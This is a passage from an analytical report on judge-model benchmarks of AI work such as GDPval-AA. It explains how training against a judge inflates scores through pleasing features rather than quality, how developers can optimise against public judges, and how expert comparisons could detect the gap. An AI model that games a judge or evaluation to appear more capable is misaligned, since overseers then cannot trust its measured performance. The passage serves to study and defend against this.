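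The share of the measured gain that reflects quality shrinks further if the pleasing features are easier to change than quality. If they vary twice as much as quality does, the chosen report gains only 0.46 standard deviations in quality, and four fifths of the measured gain comes from the pleasing features. Training repeats this selection many times, and each round leads the system to produce more of whatever the judge rewarded. The system may eventually write reports unlike any in the sample first used to compare the judge with experts, and the agreement figure from that comparison would then no longer apply.

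Using a judge model to select outputs can still improve the work. OpenAI's formatting experiment (Section 6) combined this kind of selection with other changes, and GPT-5's win rate with human experts rose. The risk is greater when the same judges, or similar ones, both guide training and grade the final product.

GDPval-AA is easy to optimise for, even unintentionally. The tasks are public, the software that runs the AI systems is open source, and the company names its judges. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark, but a developer can also run a close copy during training and release whichever version of its model scores best. Harvey's private tasks are harder to copy, although a developer could still train against the same judge models on other legal work. *Joules-to-GDP* suggests testing its own measures as training signals. Since those measures depend on a judge's verdicts, a system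 trained on them could raise its apparent economic value by learning to produce work that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge, rates favourably.

Using different judges for training and evaluation removes only the gains that come from one judge's peculiar tastes. To detect gains that come from tastes the judges share but experts don't, developers could have both groups compare the system's work with the same human deliverables before and after training. If the system's win rate rises from 50% to 70% with the judges but only from 50% to 58% with the experts, the experts' verdicts don't support 12 of the 20 points. This is another difference-in-differences calculation, and it can't be done for a leaderboard that has no human verdicts.
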